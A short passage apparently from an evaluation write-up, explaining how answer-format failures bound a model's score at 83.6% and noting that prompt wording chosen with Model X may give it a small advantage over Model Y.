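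These six paragraphs show a reader that the answer format can't have affected the score much, because the score would have been only 83.6% even if the model knew the answer in all six replies without a letter. They also show that the test doesn't measure how the model does when it answers directly. A researcher who later tests Model Y with the same wording will know that the wording was chosen using Model X, which may give X a small advantage.
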